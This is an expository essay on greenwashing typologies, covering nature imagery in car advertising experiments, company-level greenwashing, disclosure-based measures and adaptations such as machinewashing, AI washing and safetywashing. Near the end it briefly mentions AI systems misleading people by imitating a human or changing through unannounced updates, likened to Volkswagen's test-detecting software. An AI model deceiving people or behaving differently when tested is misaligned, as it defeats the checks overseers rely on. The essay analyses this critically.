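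*International environmental marketing claims* (Polonsky, Carlson and colleagues, 1997) applied the four basic types of claim to advertisements from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. *An international comparison of environmental advertising* (Carlson, Grove and colleagues, 1996) compared the same countries and distinguished substantive claims, which describe something tangible, from associative claims, which only connect the advertiser with the environment. American claims were less concrete than those from the other three countries.

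Other researchers partly repeated the 1993 study with 433 advertisements from 18 magazines published in 2009 and 2010. Contrary to the original result, they judged most of the claims acceptable, which they took as a sign that green advertising had become more trustworthy. It may have become so, but different people judged the claims twenty years apart and may have applied the same definitions differently, like TerraChoice's analysts with the hidden trade-off. TerraChoice's 2010 survey found fault with about 95% of products, so the two methods were almost certainly not equally strict.

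The matrix has no cell for a picture without words, such as the waterfall.

### Landscapes, birdsong and a car that did not exist

Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Russell (2014) proposed in *The Insidious Power of ‘Executional Greenwashing’* that nature imagery can make a brand seem greener than it is, "whether intentionally or not on the part of the advertiser". Their examples include endangered animals, natural landscapes and symbols of renewable energy.

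They based their predictions on the elaboration likelihood model, a standard psychological theory of persuasion. In this model, people who are able and motivated to think about a message weigh its arguments (the central route), while others rely on cues such as music, colours or an attractive setting (the peripheral route). The three researchers therefore expected nature imagery to influence people who know little about a product's environmental effects ("non-experts") but not those who know more ("experts"). They also expected a figure for the product's environmental performance to help only experts, and a traffic-light label, whose colour shows whether the figure is good or bad, to protect everyone.

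*Can Evoking Nature in Advertising Mislead Consumers?* (2014) reports three experiments that the same researchers ran with French consumers; a full journal article followed the next year. Nature imagery raised the brand's "ecological image", especially among people with little knowledge of the subject. Adding a raw performance figure didn't help non-experts correct their judgement, but adding a traffic-light label to the figure eliminated the effect of the imagery for both experts and non-experts. This suggests that the imagery had somewhat influenced experts too, contrary to the prediction.

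Earlier experiments by Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Fabrice Larceneux make the effect of imagery look much less certain. For *Comment prévenir le greenwashing ?* (Benoît-Moreau, Parguel and Larceneux, 2008), they showed each of 640 people, a representative sample of the French population, one of eight versions of an advertisement for an invented car. A note at the bottom gave the car's emissions as 154 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, well above the average of 130 that the European Commission wanted new cars to reach by 2012. The versions differed in whether the main colour was green or black, whether the text used the word "durablement" (which can mean "lastingly" or "sustainably") or "simplement", and whether the advertisement carried the carmaker's self-awarded environmental label.

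The experts were the 25% of participants who knew the European target, and the non-experts were the 55% who said they didn't know it. The remaining fifth, who presumably gave a wrong answer, belonged to neither group, although people who are confidently wrong may be especially easy to mislead. Among non-experts, the colour green and the word "durablement" had no significant effect. Only the label made the car and its maker seem greener, and it also improved the car's perceived quality. Among experts, the label had no effect, and green lowered all five ratings, including the advertisement's perceived sincerity.

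For *L'oiseau rend-il la marque plus écolo ?* (Benoît-Moreau, Larceneux and Parguel, 2010), the same three built a website for another invented car, the Luna L3, with emissions of 155 grams. The page had either a white background or a landscape, and some versions added the slogan "the more ecological car". A second experiment kept the landscape and added birdsong to some versions. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the brand was ecological and that the car respected the environment. The average ratings were:

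| | White background | Landscape | Landscape and birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, no slogan | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Non-experts, slogan | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Experts, no slogan | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Experts, slogan | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The slogan raised the rating in every column. The landscape and birdsong together raised it by 0.3 among non-experts who saw no slogan and by 0.1 or 0.2 in the other rows. Among experts, the landscape alone lowered the rating, and adding birdsong raised it above its original level, but each of those groups had only about 20 people, so the pattern may be due to chance. The two experiments report identical group sizes and averages for participants who saw the landscape in silence, so they seem to share those participants. The birdsong experiment is therefore not a fully independent test.

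Benoît-Moreau and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant people found the page, so their significance tests do not concern these simple averages. The landscape and the birdsong made the page more pleasant, and people who found it pleasant rated the car as greener. After the adjustment, the landscape's remaining effect on these ratings was negative in both groups. The result for birdsong was similar, though weaker among experts (p = 0.077). The researchers concluded that consumers are generally not fooled, probably because they recognise this kind of imagery as greenwashing.

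That conclusion depends on adjusting for pleasantness. If birdsong makes a page pleasant, and a pleasant page makes a car seem cleaner, then pleasantness is part of how birdsong misleads, and adjusting for it removes the effect a regulator would worry about. Visitors to a website experience the pleasantness and the suspicion together, so the unadjusted averages are the better guide to their combined effect. For non-experts, those averages show a small effect at most.

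The experiments also do not cleanly separate claims from execution. The 2008 and 2010 papers treat the self-awarded label and the phrase "more ecological" as elements of execution, but the phrase is a claim, and a label implies one. These two elements had the most reliable effects, while the colour green and the landscape, which assert nothing, had weak, inconsistent or negative effects.

### Adding a true number

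European law already required carmakers to show emissions in printed advertising, so the experiments could test whether a true figure corrects a false impression. Many people ignore the figure. In the 2010 study, 48% of participants didn't remember it, and only 25% recalled the right value.

People who do notice an emissions figure may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Larceneux (2012), in *Aux frontières de la publicité mensongère*, showed 198 people a site for an invented car with emissions of 155 grams. The site had either no nature imagery, a landscape, or a landscape and birdsong. The imagery did not affect experts, and experts who remembered the emissions figure thought less of the car. Non-experts rated the car as greener the more nature the site contained, but only if they remembered the figure. The researchers suggest that displaying emissions makes a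 carmaker look confident about them, so people who can't interpret the number find the landscape more believable.

But all the participants saw the number, and the researchers compared those who remembered it with those who didn't. People who remember an emissions figure probably differ in other ways too, such as how carefully they read the page.

Parguel and Benoît-Moreau (2013), in *Counterproductive Environmental Performance Displays*, came closer to a proper test by randomly assigning who saw an emissions figure. They showed 422 people a page for the Luna L3 with no emissions figure, with 149 grams, with 209 grams, or with 149 grams and a colour-coded scale from A to G. Nature imagery was not part of the comparison. Non-experts who saw no figure gave the brand an average ecological rating of 4.12. Those who saw and remembered 149 grams, a figure worse than the target, gave it 5.11. With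 209 grams the average was 4.41, not significantly different from 4.12. Experts reacted sensibly, with averages of 4.34 for no figure, 4.15 for 149 grams and 2.04 for 209.

The coloured scale lowered the non-experts' rating from about 5.05 to 4.06. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two averages, but the paper's other calculations make the direction clear.) The study's main weakness is that it dropped participants who misremembered what they had seen, which left 270 people for one analysis and 215 for the others. Dropping them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

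Still, this is the clearest example of an advertisement that may mislead without a false claim. The figure of 149 grams is true, precise and required by law, and it would count as acceptable in the 1993 matrix. But non-experts seem to have taken its presence as a good sign. Parguel and Benoît-Moreau argue that experts process the number's value, while non-experts react to its format. If so, a technical figure can influence non-experts in the same way as a picture of a forest.

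The evidence on labels is also mixed. Another 2013 paper, *The power of 'executional greenwashing'. Evidence from the automotive sector*, reports an experiment with a representative French sample. Nature imagery misled people whatever their expertise, and performance labels could not counteract it. Labels helped only experts, and only when the advertisement had a neutral setting. In 2014, however, Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Russell reported that a traffic-light label removed the effect for both experts and non-experts.

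These results consistently show that a raw emissions figure doesn't protect non-experts. They conflict on whether imagery misleads experts and whether a coloured label is enough to correct the effect, and the 2008 and 2010 studies leave some doubt about whether imagery misleads anyone very much. The evidence is also narrow, because the experiments come largely from overlapping groups of researchers and tested French consumers on cars, mostly invented ones seen once on a screen. Parguel and Benoît-Moreau themselves call for tests in other countries and with well-known brands, about which people already have opinions.

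### How to prove each kind

A false claim is the easiest problem to prove. Anyone who holds the detergent container can tell that it is plastic, not recycled paper. An omission takes more work, since the critic has to find the missing fact and argue that it matters. For a vague claim, the critic can show that the words have several reasonable meanings and that the product fits only some of them. In all these cases, other people can repeat the check because they can read the same words.

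Whether an omission or a vague term misleads also depends partly on the audience. Every advertisement leaves out most facts about a product, and an omission misleads only if readers assume something false without the missing fact. Critics usually rely on common sense to judge what readers assume, which seems reasonable for a cup labelled "recyclable" but less so for the airline's remark about forests.

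Executional deception has to be measured, because common sense is an unreliable guide to it. In the 2008 experiment, green ink had no effect or a negative one, although common sense would have predicted that it makes a car look greener. To prove the deception, a researcher has to show one group the advertisement with the image and a similar group the same advertisement without it, ask both about the product's environmental performance, and compare their answers with the truth. Proving that the design of a chart in an AI developer's launch post is deceptive requires the same kind of test.

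The French experiments carried out the first two steps fairly well but not the last. They measured agreement that a brand "is ecological", which is an impression, so no fact makes a rating of 4.5 more accurate than 4.8. Asking people to guess the car's emissions or rank it among its rivals would be better. If visitors to the plain page guessed 155 grams on average and visitors to the landscape page guessed 130, the landscape would have created a measurable false belief.

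Surveys of advertising usually count images instead of making this measurement. The 2008 paper describes how the French advertising industry's standards body and the state environment agency reviewed 17,129 advertisements from the second half of 2007. They found 508 with an environmental theme, had reservations about 12.2% of those and classed 5.9% as clear breaches of the rules. The problems included using wind turbines to illustrate polluting products and showing motor vehicles in natural areas. Greenpeace's *Three shades of green(washing)* (2022), a study of companies' social media, calls nature imagery "nature-rinsing" and treats it as the subtlest of its three shades.

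Counts like these show how often companies use such images and where a researcher might look for deception. They can't establish that anyone formed a false belief, so calling every counted image "executional greenwashing" assumes that the images mislead people, which an experiment would have to show.

### The objection that all advertising uses pleasant images

Advertisers put cars on empty mountain roads and perfume next to waterfalls because people like looking at such scenery. If a landscape counts as deception, it is hard to see which advertisements wouldn't be deceptive. Benoît-Moreau and colleagues took this worry seriously in 2010. They wrote that creating an attractive atmosphere is the core of an advertiser's work, and they doubted that regulators could restrict it.

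The usual reply is that an advertisement misleads only if it creates a false belief about environmental performance. A car advertisement set on a mountain road passes this test if the scenery only makes people want the car, but fails if it makes them think the car pollutes less than it does, whatever the advertiser intended. Images that remind people of nature without changing what they believe also pass, and these may make up much of the nature imagery in advertising.

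The reply works as a definition, but the 2010 results suggest that the two effects are hard to separate in practice. People's ratings of how pleasant the page was predicted how green they thought the car was far better than either the slogan or the landscape did. The researchers suspected a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others connected with it. If they were right, pictures of an elegant kitchen or a city at night might also make the car seem cleaner, and nature would have no special power to mislead. The researchers measured pleasantness but did not vary it separately, so the link may also run the other way. People who already liked the car may have rated everything about it more highly.

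Benoît-Moreau and colleagues proposed an experiment comparing the landscape with an equally pleasant image that doesn't evoke nature. If the landscape makes the car seem greener than the other image does, there is a case for rules specifically about nature imagery. If both images have the same effect, banning landscapes would achieve nothing, because advertisers could switch to another attractive picture that would mislead people just as much. Regulators would then do better to require information that non-experts can understand, such as a coloured scale.

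Regulators have found words easier to deal with. By 2008, according to the first of the French papers, Norway had banned carmakers from calling their cars "clean", "green" or "environmentally friendly".

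## How does misleading about a company differ from misleading about a product?

Delmas and Burbano split TerraChoice's definition of greenwashing into two parts. Product-level greenwashing misleads consumers about the environmental benefits of a product or service, while company-level greenwashing (they write "firm-level") misleads them about the company's environmental practices. A ban on calling a car "clean", for example, might not stop a carmaker from describing itself that way.

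Their product-level example is LG refrigerators that carried the Energy Star label. Ten of the certified models listed the wrong energy use and did not meet the efficiency standard. A laboratory could find the error by measuring a refrigerator's electricity use and comparing it with the label.

Their company-level example is General Electric's "Ecomagination" campaign, which advertised the company's environmental work while it was lobbying against new clean-air requirements from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Measuring a product would not settle this case, because every advertisement in the campaign could have been accurate. A critic has to look at what else the company was doing, as Westerveld did with the hotel, and argue that the lobbying made the campaign misleading. General Electric might have replied that it supported clean air but thought the requirements were badly designed.

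Delmas and Burbano describe all seven of TerraChoice's sins as product-level greenwashing. They give no argument for this, but it fits TerraChoice's tests, none of which covers the manufacturer's lobbying.

Other researchers have applied the sins more widely. Markham, Khare and Beckman (2014) thought they could help detect greenwashing about companies as well as products. Baum (2012), who used them to analyse magazine advertisements, saw a hidden trade-off in energy companies that advertise new sources of energy while drilling for oil in unexplored areas. Vagueness and missing proof are easy to apply to companies, since "a sustainable company" is no clearer than "all natural". The hidden trade-off applies less well, because a large company has far more attributes than a roll of paper towels, and almost any true statement about it leaves out something important.

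SC Johnson's Greenlist logo is a borderline case because it appeared on products but stood for the company's internal programme. Delmas and Burbano count it as a false label and report that SC Johnson settled class actions over it, though the settlements don't establish that the logo misled anyone.

### Who checks companies?

In 2011, American federal rules on greenwashing covered the advertising of products and services but not misleading messages about a company's overall environmental performance. Delmas and Burbano thought a rule against such messages would deter greenwashing, but that the difficulty of measuring it made this "a daunting regulatory challenge". The authorities rarely enforced even the product rule. The FTC brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. The new EU directive goes further, because its ban on partly true claims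 covers claims about a whole business.

Campaigners have filled some of the gap. Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of NGO Activism*, collected allegations by non-governmental organisations around the world about misleading environmental and social claims. The campaigns mostly target large, visible companies that sell to consumers or produce oil and gas, and they focus on consumer material such as advertisements, labels and packaging. An advertisement can be about a company, so this doesn't show that campaigners neglect company-level greenwashing. But a misleading passage deep in an investor report is probably more likely to go unnoticed than a misleading label.

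### Talk and performance

Delmas and Burbano's grid classifies companies rather than statements. Its two criteria are whether a company performs well or badly and whether it communicates positively about its performance.

| | Poor environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive communication | Greenwashing company | Vocal green company |
| No communication | Silent brown company | Silent green company |

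Delmas and Burbano classify companies by their environmental performance and how much they communicate about it. They treat both dimensions as continuous but divide each in two for simplicity, which gives four types of company. A vocal green company becomes a greenwashing company if its performance declines, and a silent polluter becomes one if it starts to advertise its environmental performance. A greenwashing company can stop greenwashing by performing better or by no longer talking about its performance. Delmas and Burbano treat performance as fixed and aim their recommendations at getting polluters to stop talking, which would reduce greenwashing without reducing pollution.

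The grid has no row for companies that publicise their own faults, because Delmas and Burbano assume that doing so would be counterproductive for a polluter. Yet in the same article they praise two companies for doing nearly that. The clothing company Patagonia ran a website that described both the good and bad effects of its products, and in 2008 the head of Walmart told an audience, "We're not green."

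The grid also requires a single verdict on each company, but many companies perform well in some areas and badly in others. A company with efficient factories and a badly polluting mine doesn't clearly fit in any column. Even LG is hard to place, because ten mislabelled refrigerator models don't show whether the company as a whole performs well or badly. If it performs well, the grid classes it as a vocal green company, even though its labels were wrong.

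Statements about a company are also harder to check because they often concern what it intends to do, whereas a statement about a refrigerator's energy use is right or wrong on the day the label goes on. Delmas and Burbano point to organisational inertia, the tendency of large, old organisations to change slowly. Their example is Bob Dudley, who became head of BP after the explosion at its Macondo oil well. The press accused him of doing "little but talk about improving safety". Delmas and Burbano suggest that he may have intended real changes that took longer than he expected. An outsider could not have known at the time whether he was reforming BP slowly or only talking about it.

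Long-term climate promises have the same problem. According to the Erb Institute's *Are companies’ ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?*, more than a third of the world's largest companies have made net-zero commitments, usually to cut or balance out all their greenhouse gas emissions by a future year. Critics can examine the plan and the early results, but they can't yet check the outcome.

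### Five company-level types

Contreras-Pacheco and Claasen (2017) list five types of company-level greenwashing in *Fuzzy reporting as a way for a company to greenwash*. Four come from Greenpeace, and the fifth, fuzzy reporting, comes from a book by the management scholar Pascual Berrone. The examples below are invented, except the one about General Electric.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
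| Dirty business | A company in an inherently unsustainable business promotes green practices or products that don't represent the business | A coal company advertises the solar panels on its head office |
| Ad bluster | Advertising exaggerates achievements or presents side projects, which diverts attention from the main environmental problem | An airline advertises its recycled cutlery |
| Political spin | A company influences governments or regulations to its own benefit and at the expense of sustainability, often citing the taxes it pays or the people it employs | General Electric lobbies against clean-air requirements |
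| "It's the law, stupid!" | A company presents something the law already requires as an achievement or commitment | An American factory boasts of disclosing toxic releases that it must disclose under a 1986 law |
| Fuzzy reporting | A company uses its sustainability report, in which readers can't answer back, to twist the truth or improve its image | A mining company's report describes its safety training and omits a fine for a spill |

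"It's the law, stupid!" is TerraChoice's "irrelevance" applied to a company, and is the easiest of the five to check because a critic only has to find the law. "Dirty business" resembles TerraChoice's "lesser of two evils" and has the same weakness. A reader has to decide that an entire industry is unsustainable before applying it, so people who disagree about nuclear power or beef will also disagree about when the label applies.

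Dirty business and ad bluster also overlap. The coal company's solar panels fit both, and so does a real case described in *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing* (Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, 2024). BP advertised its low-carbon energy products without saying what proportion of its business they made up. A reader who objects to the oil industry as such will call this dirty business. One who objects only to the missing proportion will call it ad bluster, and could accept the same advertisement if BP added the figure.

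Political spin is an odd category because its definition describes what a company does rather than what it says. A company that lobbies against environmental rules but never advertises itself as green fits the definition without misleading anyone about its record. General Electric's lobbying became evidence of greenwashing only because the company was also running its Ecomagination campaign at the time.

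The evidence for fuzzy reporting as a way to detect greenwashing comes from a single case. Contreras-Pacheco and Claasen examined what happened before, during and after an environmental incident in Colombia to find signs that a company's sustainability reporting could mislead people after a crisis. One incident can show what the category means, but not how common the practice is or whether the same signs would separate misleading reports from honest ones elsewhere.

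### Six more sins from the fracking debate

The sociologist Stephen Scanlan (2017) studied how the oil and gas industry talked about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock at high pressure. He added six sins to TerraChoice's seven: false hopes, fearmongering, broken promises, injustice, hazardous consequences, and profits over people and the environment.

The first three sins describe communication, since a company that never said anything in public could not commit them. Fearmongering means making people feel insecure about what will happen if they don't accept fracking. Scanlan describes how the industry invoked the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, terrorism and unstable fuel prices to change how the public saw the risks. A coder could look for such references in an advertisement, though not every mention of energy security is fearmongering.

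Broken promises are easier to check, though only years later. The industry promised that mineral rights and economic development would enrich poor rural communities, but Scanlan cites evidence that some were left with irreversible damage. A researcher can compare the promised income with what the communities received.

False hopes are harder to identify without taking sides. Scanlan's argument draws on critics who doubt that new technology can reconcile industrial growth with environmental protection, and who think that believing it can does harm. Someone who shares their view will find false hope in any advertisement about cleaner drilling, while someone who doesn't will want to know whether the drilling is cleaner.

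Injustice is only partly about communication. Scanlan observes that the messages he studied are aimed at people who benefit from fracking without bearing the consequences, and not directly at the communities it affects most. A researcher can establish whom a campaign is aimed at. But the injustice lies mainly in who gets the money and who gets the polluted water, and that would remain if the industry advertised in every affected town.

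The last two sins, hazardous consequences and profits over people and the environment, mostly condemn the industry. Scanlan links hazardous consequences to greenwashing by arguing that messages distract the public from dangers other people face. Any of the other categories could describe that distraction, so this one adds only the danger. A company could put profits over people and the environment without saying anything about it, or while admitting it. Scanlan calls this potentially the greatest sin of all, and it may be, but the label doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular statement misleads.

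### Policies that nobody carries out, and policies that don't help

Many company-level claims concern policies. Organisation theorists use the term decoupling when a policy doesn't bring about what it was supposed to. They usually mean policy-practice decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argue that this usage obscures a more common and more consequential kind, means-ends decoupling, in which a company carries out its policy but the policy does little to achieve its goal.

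Suppose a clothing company promises to inspect the dye works that supply it, to make nearby rivers cleaner. If it never inspects them, it has failed to carry out its policy. If inspectors visit every site and fill in every form, but the dye works keep dumping waste at night, the company has carried out its policy and the rivers are still as dirty as before.

Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling to spread because outsiders increasingly demand accountability and transparency, which pushes organisations to do what their policies say. Organisations monitor and evaluate their activities even when nobody can easily tell whether those activities serve their goals. According to Bromley and Powell, internal structures then become more complex, the organisation constantly reforms itself, and resources often move away from its core goals. The clothing company might set up an inspection department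 and rewrite its checklist every year, using money that could have paid for water treatment. Bromley and Powell's statement that means-ends decoupling is more prevalent is a judgement based on a review of earlier research, not a count of cases.

The two kinds require different evidence. An audit of the clothing company's records would show whether the inspections took place, but someone would have to test the river to find out whether they work. Means-ends decoupling isn't necessarily deceptive, because the company may sincerely believe that its inspections work. It misleads people only if it gives them an unjustified impression of what the inspections achieve.

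A company can tell the truth about its inspections and still give the impression that they made rivers cleaner. It might report 400 inspections under the heading "Cleaner rivers", and a reader could expose the problem by asking for the river data. It might also credit its inspections when a river became cleaner because a dye works had closed. That is harder to expose, because a critic has to work out what would have happened without the inspections, perhaps by comparing the river with similar ones where nobody inspected anything.

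### A product designed to pass the test

Volkswagen promoted its diesel cars as environmentally friendly while programming them to recognise emissions tests and change their behaviour to pass. Siano, Vollero and colleagues (2017) concluded that existing types of greenwashing, such as decoupling and attention deflection (drawing attention to minor issues), didn't cover this. They added a type called deceptive manipulation, in which a company alters its practices to make its green claims look true.

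Volkswagen's claims and LG's labels would both count as fibbing on TerraChoice's list, since in both cases the product performed worse than the seller said. This classification is correct, but it hides a difference in how the claims could be checked. Retesting one of the ten LG refrigerators would have exposed the error, while repeating the official test on a Volkswagen would have seemed to confirm the claim. Only a test that the car did not detect as a test could have revealed the problem.

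The Volkswagen case also involves both product and company. The false impression was about particular cars, but people inside the company had to decide to produce software that detected a test, so the cars became evidence about Volkswagen's conduct. Such software is very hard to explain as carelessness. Mislabelled refrigerators are weaker evidence about a company's conduct, because a company can publish a wrong number carelessly.

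In a Columbia Business School article on the Volkswagen scandal, Burbano argues that companies should disclose more about their environmental performance so that watchdogs can hold them to what they disclose. This common remedy would help against a company that says little or publishes only its best figures. It would not have helped much against Volkswagen as long as the disclosed emissions came from the tests that its cars were built to pass.

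### Four cells, two of them nearly empty

Combining the distinction between product and company with the one between claims and execution gives four kinds of greenwashing, which the entries below illustrate.

| | Misleading by claims | Misleading by execution |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "All natural" on a detergent | A waterfall on the detergent bottle |
| Company | "We care about the planet", from a heavy polluter | Forest photographs throughout an oil company's sustainability report |

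Research has concentrated on the top left cell. In a set of 67 academic articles on greenwashing from 2011 to 2018, ten set out the seven sins, while only two dealt with either kind of executional greenwashing (the two cells on the right). The table therefore shows where greenwashing could occur, including two forms with very little research behind them.

The few executional studies don't belong entirely in the product row either. The French experiments with landscapes and birdsong asked people about both the brand and the car. If a landscape improves a brand's reputation, it may influence what people think of the company as much as what they think of the car. An experiment could separate the two effects by asking people about another product from the same manufacturer.

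The left-hand column has a similar problem. The 1993 claim matrix belongs in both cells because it includes image claims, which concern a company's reputation. Advertisers also deliberately combine the company and product levels. A claim that a detergent comes "from a company that cares" is about the company but is used to sell the product, so two coders could reasonably put it in different rows.

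### Measuring the gap

Many researchers have since tried to measure company-level greenwashing. Lublóy and colleagues searched in early 2024 and found 111 studies that calculated it from existing data, such as company reports and commercial ratings. Of these, 52 examined Chinese companies, 20 examined American ones and 30 covered many countries. Some studies used more than one measure. In total, 78 measures compared what companies say with what they do (decoupling), 23 compared what companies publish with what they could have published (selective disclosure), and 19 used more specialised data or methods.

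The most common measure of selective disclosure comes from Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) and uses Trucost, a database of companies' environmental impacts. It subtracts one proportion from another:

Score = (relevant indicators disclosed ÷ all relevant indicators) − (estimated environmental cost of the disclosed indicators ÷ the company's total estimated environmental cost)

A company with ten relevant indicators might disclose eight minor ones that account for 20% of its environmental cost. It would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is high given the maximum of 1. If it disclosed all ten, it would score zero.

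The measure captures a company's habit of publishing its harmless numbers but, as Lublóy and colleagues point out, not its environmental results. If the company halved every kind of pollution and disclosed the same indicators, both costs in the second fraction would halve and the score would stay at 0.6. A disclosed figure also counts in full whether or not it is accurate, and misleading text doesn't affect the score.

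Ten studies of Chinese companies used another approach, which Huang and colleagues developed in 2019. Researchers check a company's reports for 20 topics that it ought to cover, such as water consumption and compliance with environmental law. They calculate the percentage of topics that the company leaves out and the percentage of its disclosures that are symbolic, meaning general and hard to verify. The greenwashing score is the geometric mean of the two percentages, which is the square root of their product. A company that covers ten of the 20 topics, five of them symbolically, gets 50% on both measures and a score of 50.

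Because the score multiplies the two percentages, a company that leaves out none of the 20 topics gets a perfect score of zero, even if its report covers them all in generalities that no reader could check. Lublóy and colleagues raise other problems, including that the scoring is subjective and assumes every topic matters equally in every industry.

The most widely used measure, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020, appears in 30 of the studies. It treats a company as greenwashing if, compared with its peers, it discloses a lot of environmental, social and governance data but performs poorly. The measure relies on a Bloomberg score based on how much data a company discloses, whether the data makes it look good or bad, so a heavy polluter that openly publishes all its worst figures can look like a greenwasher.

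On the Trucost measure, the same polluter would score zero, because it has withheld nothing. The two measures therefore score candour in opposite ways. The Trucost measure treats greenwashing as withholding bad news, while the other treats it as looking transparent while performing badly. Both definitions are reasonable, but a finding that large companies greenwash more than small ones, for example, could depend on which measure the researchers picked. Lublóy and colleagues also criticise Yu's measure for not properly accounting for differences between industries.

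Most of these measures only identify companies that might be greenwashing. Lublóy and colleagues found only nine studies that used actual incidents, an approach they consider promising. In one of them, Xia and colleagues (2023) compared companies' reports with official environmental penalties and counted a company as greenwashing if it had not disclosed a penalty it received. A reader can repeat that check with the penalty notice and the report. The method has little use in countries with strict disclosure rules and a free press, where almost all penalties become public, and it misses any harm that the authorities never punished.

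## How have others adapted greenwashing categories to AI?

Researchers and essayists have adapted greenwashing to AI several times but have classified different things. "Machinewashing" concerns claims about ethical AI, and "AI washing" concerns exaggerated claims of using AI. "Safetywashing" has at least three meanings, depending on whether a company, a research result or a model's test scores give too favourable an impression of safety.

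### Machinewashing

The word "machinewashing" appeared in 2018. The next year, researchers from the MIT Media Lab used it in *The Boston Globe* to describe public relations campaigns that suggested progress on the harms of AI without giving anyone a way to verify it. In 2022 business ethicists developed a typology of machinewashing by applying research on greenwashing to AI. They defined machinewashing as a strategy of misleading people about ethical AI through communication or action. Companies can do this with words, visuals, omissions, symbolic action and lobbying.

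Misleading words include vague principles, such as a promise of "trustworthy" AI, and exaggerations, such as IBM's claim that its Watson system was "helping doctors outthink cancer". The best-known misleading visual is Sophia, a humanoid show robot that critics said gave the public and policymakers a false picture of AI. Omission covers withheld information, selective disclosure and incomplete comparisons. For example, a company might make misleading claims about patents to keep outside assessors from seeing its code. Symbolic action includes ethics boards, in-house philosophers and working groups that achieve nothing. Lobbying can be open or covert, and it can target academics as well as legislators. Critics have accused technology companies of steering the debate by funding university institutes that study AI ethics.

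The categories of words, omissions and visuals carry over easily from the research on claims and execution. Symbolic action resembles decoupling. Lobbying as a category has the same weakness as Greenpeace's "political spin", because lobbying needn't mislead anyone. The ethicists also present lobbying as a way machinewashing goes beyond greenwashing, but they include it in their own list of greenwashing practices.

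They add that an AI system can itself mislead people, for instance by imitating a human or by gaining a new use through an unannounced software update. This has a precedent in Volkswagen's cars, which ran software that misled emissions testers.

A bigger problem is that two of the best examples, IBM's claim and the robot Sophia, don't fit the definition. Both gave people an exaggerated idea of what AI could do, but neither had much to do with whether the AI was ethical.

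### Which differences from greenwashing still hold?

The ethicists warned against copying greenwashing categories blindly, because AI differs from environmental harm. Among other differences, they mentioned that AI had few watchdogs, its harms were hard to see, outsiders couldn't understand how it worked, and software could change after release.

The shortage of watchdogs has eased, at least for models. Government institutes now test some of them, and small groups can too. For *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), five researchers working independently of any institution, ran safety tests on up to 22 models. Company-level claims still get fewer checks.

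An oil spill still makes a more striking image than a biased algorithm. Some of the dangers developers now test for, such as cyberattacks, are easier to imagine. But in their safety claims, developers often say that something won't happen, and a prevented harm can't be photographed.

Outsiders can't read a closed model's workings, but they can test its behaviour. This qualifies the ethicists' point about opacity, which was that outsiders could hardly assess an AI system unless the company shared its code or accepted an audit. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 53 open and closed models, using about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end processors. That much computing is expensive, but it doesn't require a developer's permission.

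AI models still differ from appliances in that they can change after release. A refrigerator that meets its efficiency standard in the shop will have the same design next month. Wang and colleagues tested models on the companies' own servers and warned that they couldn't fully control which version of a model answered. Someone who repeats a test and gets a different result may therefore have tested a different system. A safety claim that was true at launch can also become false even if its wording stays the same.

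### AI washing

AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a product's use of AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) describes six types and pairs each with a greenwashing counterpart.

| Type | AI example | Greenwashing counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious AI | A company sells a workflow of fixed rules as "AI-powered" | A product is "100% eco-friendly" but has no certification |
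| Overstated autonomy or capability | A service that relies on people advertises itself as fully autonomous | A hybrid car is "zero-emissions" |
| Vague terminology | "Smart" or "deep learning", with no technical detail | "Green" or "natural", with no criteria |
| Symbolic implementation | A company adds a basic model that doesn't change the results | A small "recycled" label on a product whose manufacture still pollutes |
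| Omitted limitations | A company doesn't disclose that people check the outputs | A company doesn't disclose its suppliers' emissions |
| Ethics washing or trustwashing | An ethics pledge without a policy, board or audits | A sustainability pledge that changes nothing |

The hybrid car and the supposedly autonomous service match better than the first pair, because both involve a false statement that a test could expose. In the first pair, calling fixed rules "AI-powered" is arguably false, while "100% eco-friendly" is unproven and vague.

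AI washing is mostly a different subject from safety. A company engaged in AI washing wants its product to look more capable than it is, while a developer making a safety claim often has reason to play down what its model can do. For example, the developer might understate how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

Elsayed's example of human checking shows the difference. A company that wants to look advanced has a reason to hide the people who check its system's outputs, because they make the system seem less autonomous, while a company that wants to look safe has a reason to exaggerate how much those people check. A product can also contain exactly the AI that its seller advertises and still be dangerous, so passing every test for AI washing doesn't show that it is safe.

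The last two types do carry over, at least in part, because a safety claim can omit a known limitation and a developer can publish a safety pledge with no policy behind it. Elsayed calls the work a "conceptual foundation", and the typology's generic examples only illustrate what each type means. They don't show how common each type is or whether different readers would apply the types in the same way.

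### Safetywashing by companies

Two online essays, published in 2022 and 2023, applied the idea of greenwashing to AI safety. The second writer noticed the first essay only after drafting their own, so the two writers seem to have thought of the analogy independently.

The 2022 essay proposes the word "safetywashing" for people who present themselves or their projects as friendlier to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, than they are. Its greenwashing example is the oil company Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Chevron reportedly spent little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, although the essayist warned that this claim came from a book hostile to the company. The essay's AI example is a start-up that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and called this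 the "safest path to general intelligence". The essayist guessed that the project would do harm, but knew nothing about it beyond the company's website.

The 2023 essay lists several tactics. A company might choose whichever approach to safety is convenient, or say "safety" when it means that its AI is unbiased or polite. It might build up a safety team and show it to journalists without giving it much power, or promote the idea that people who worry about AI are crazy.

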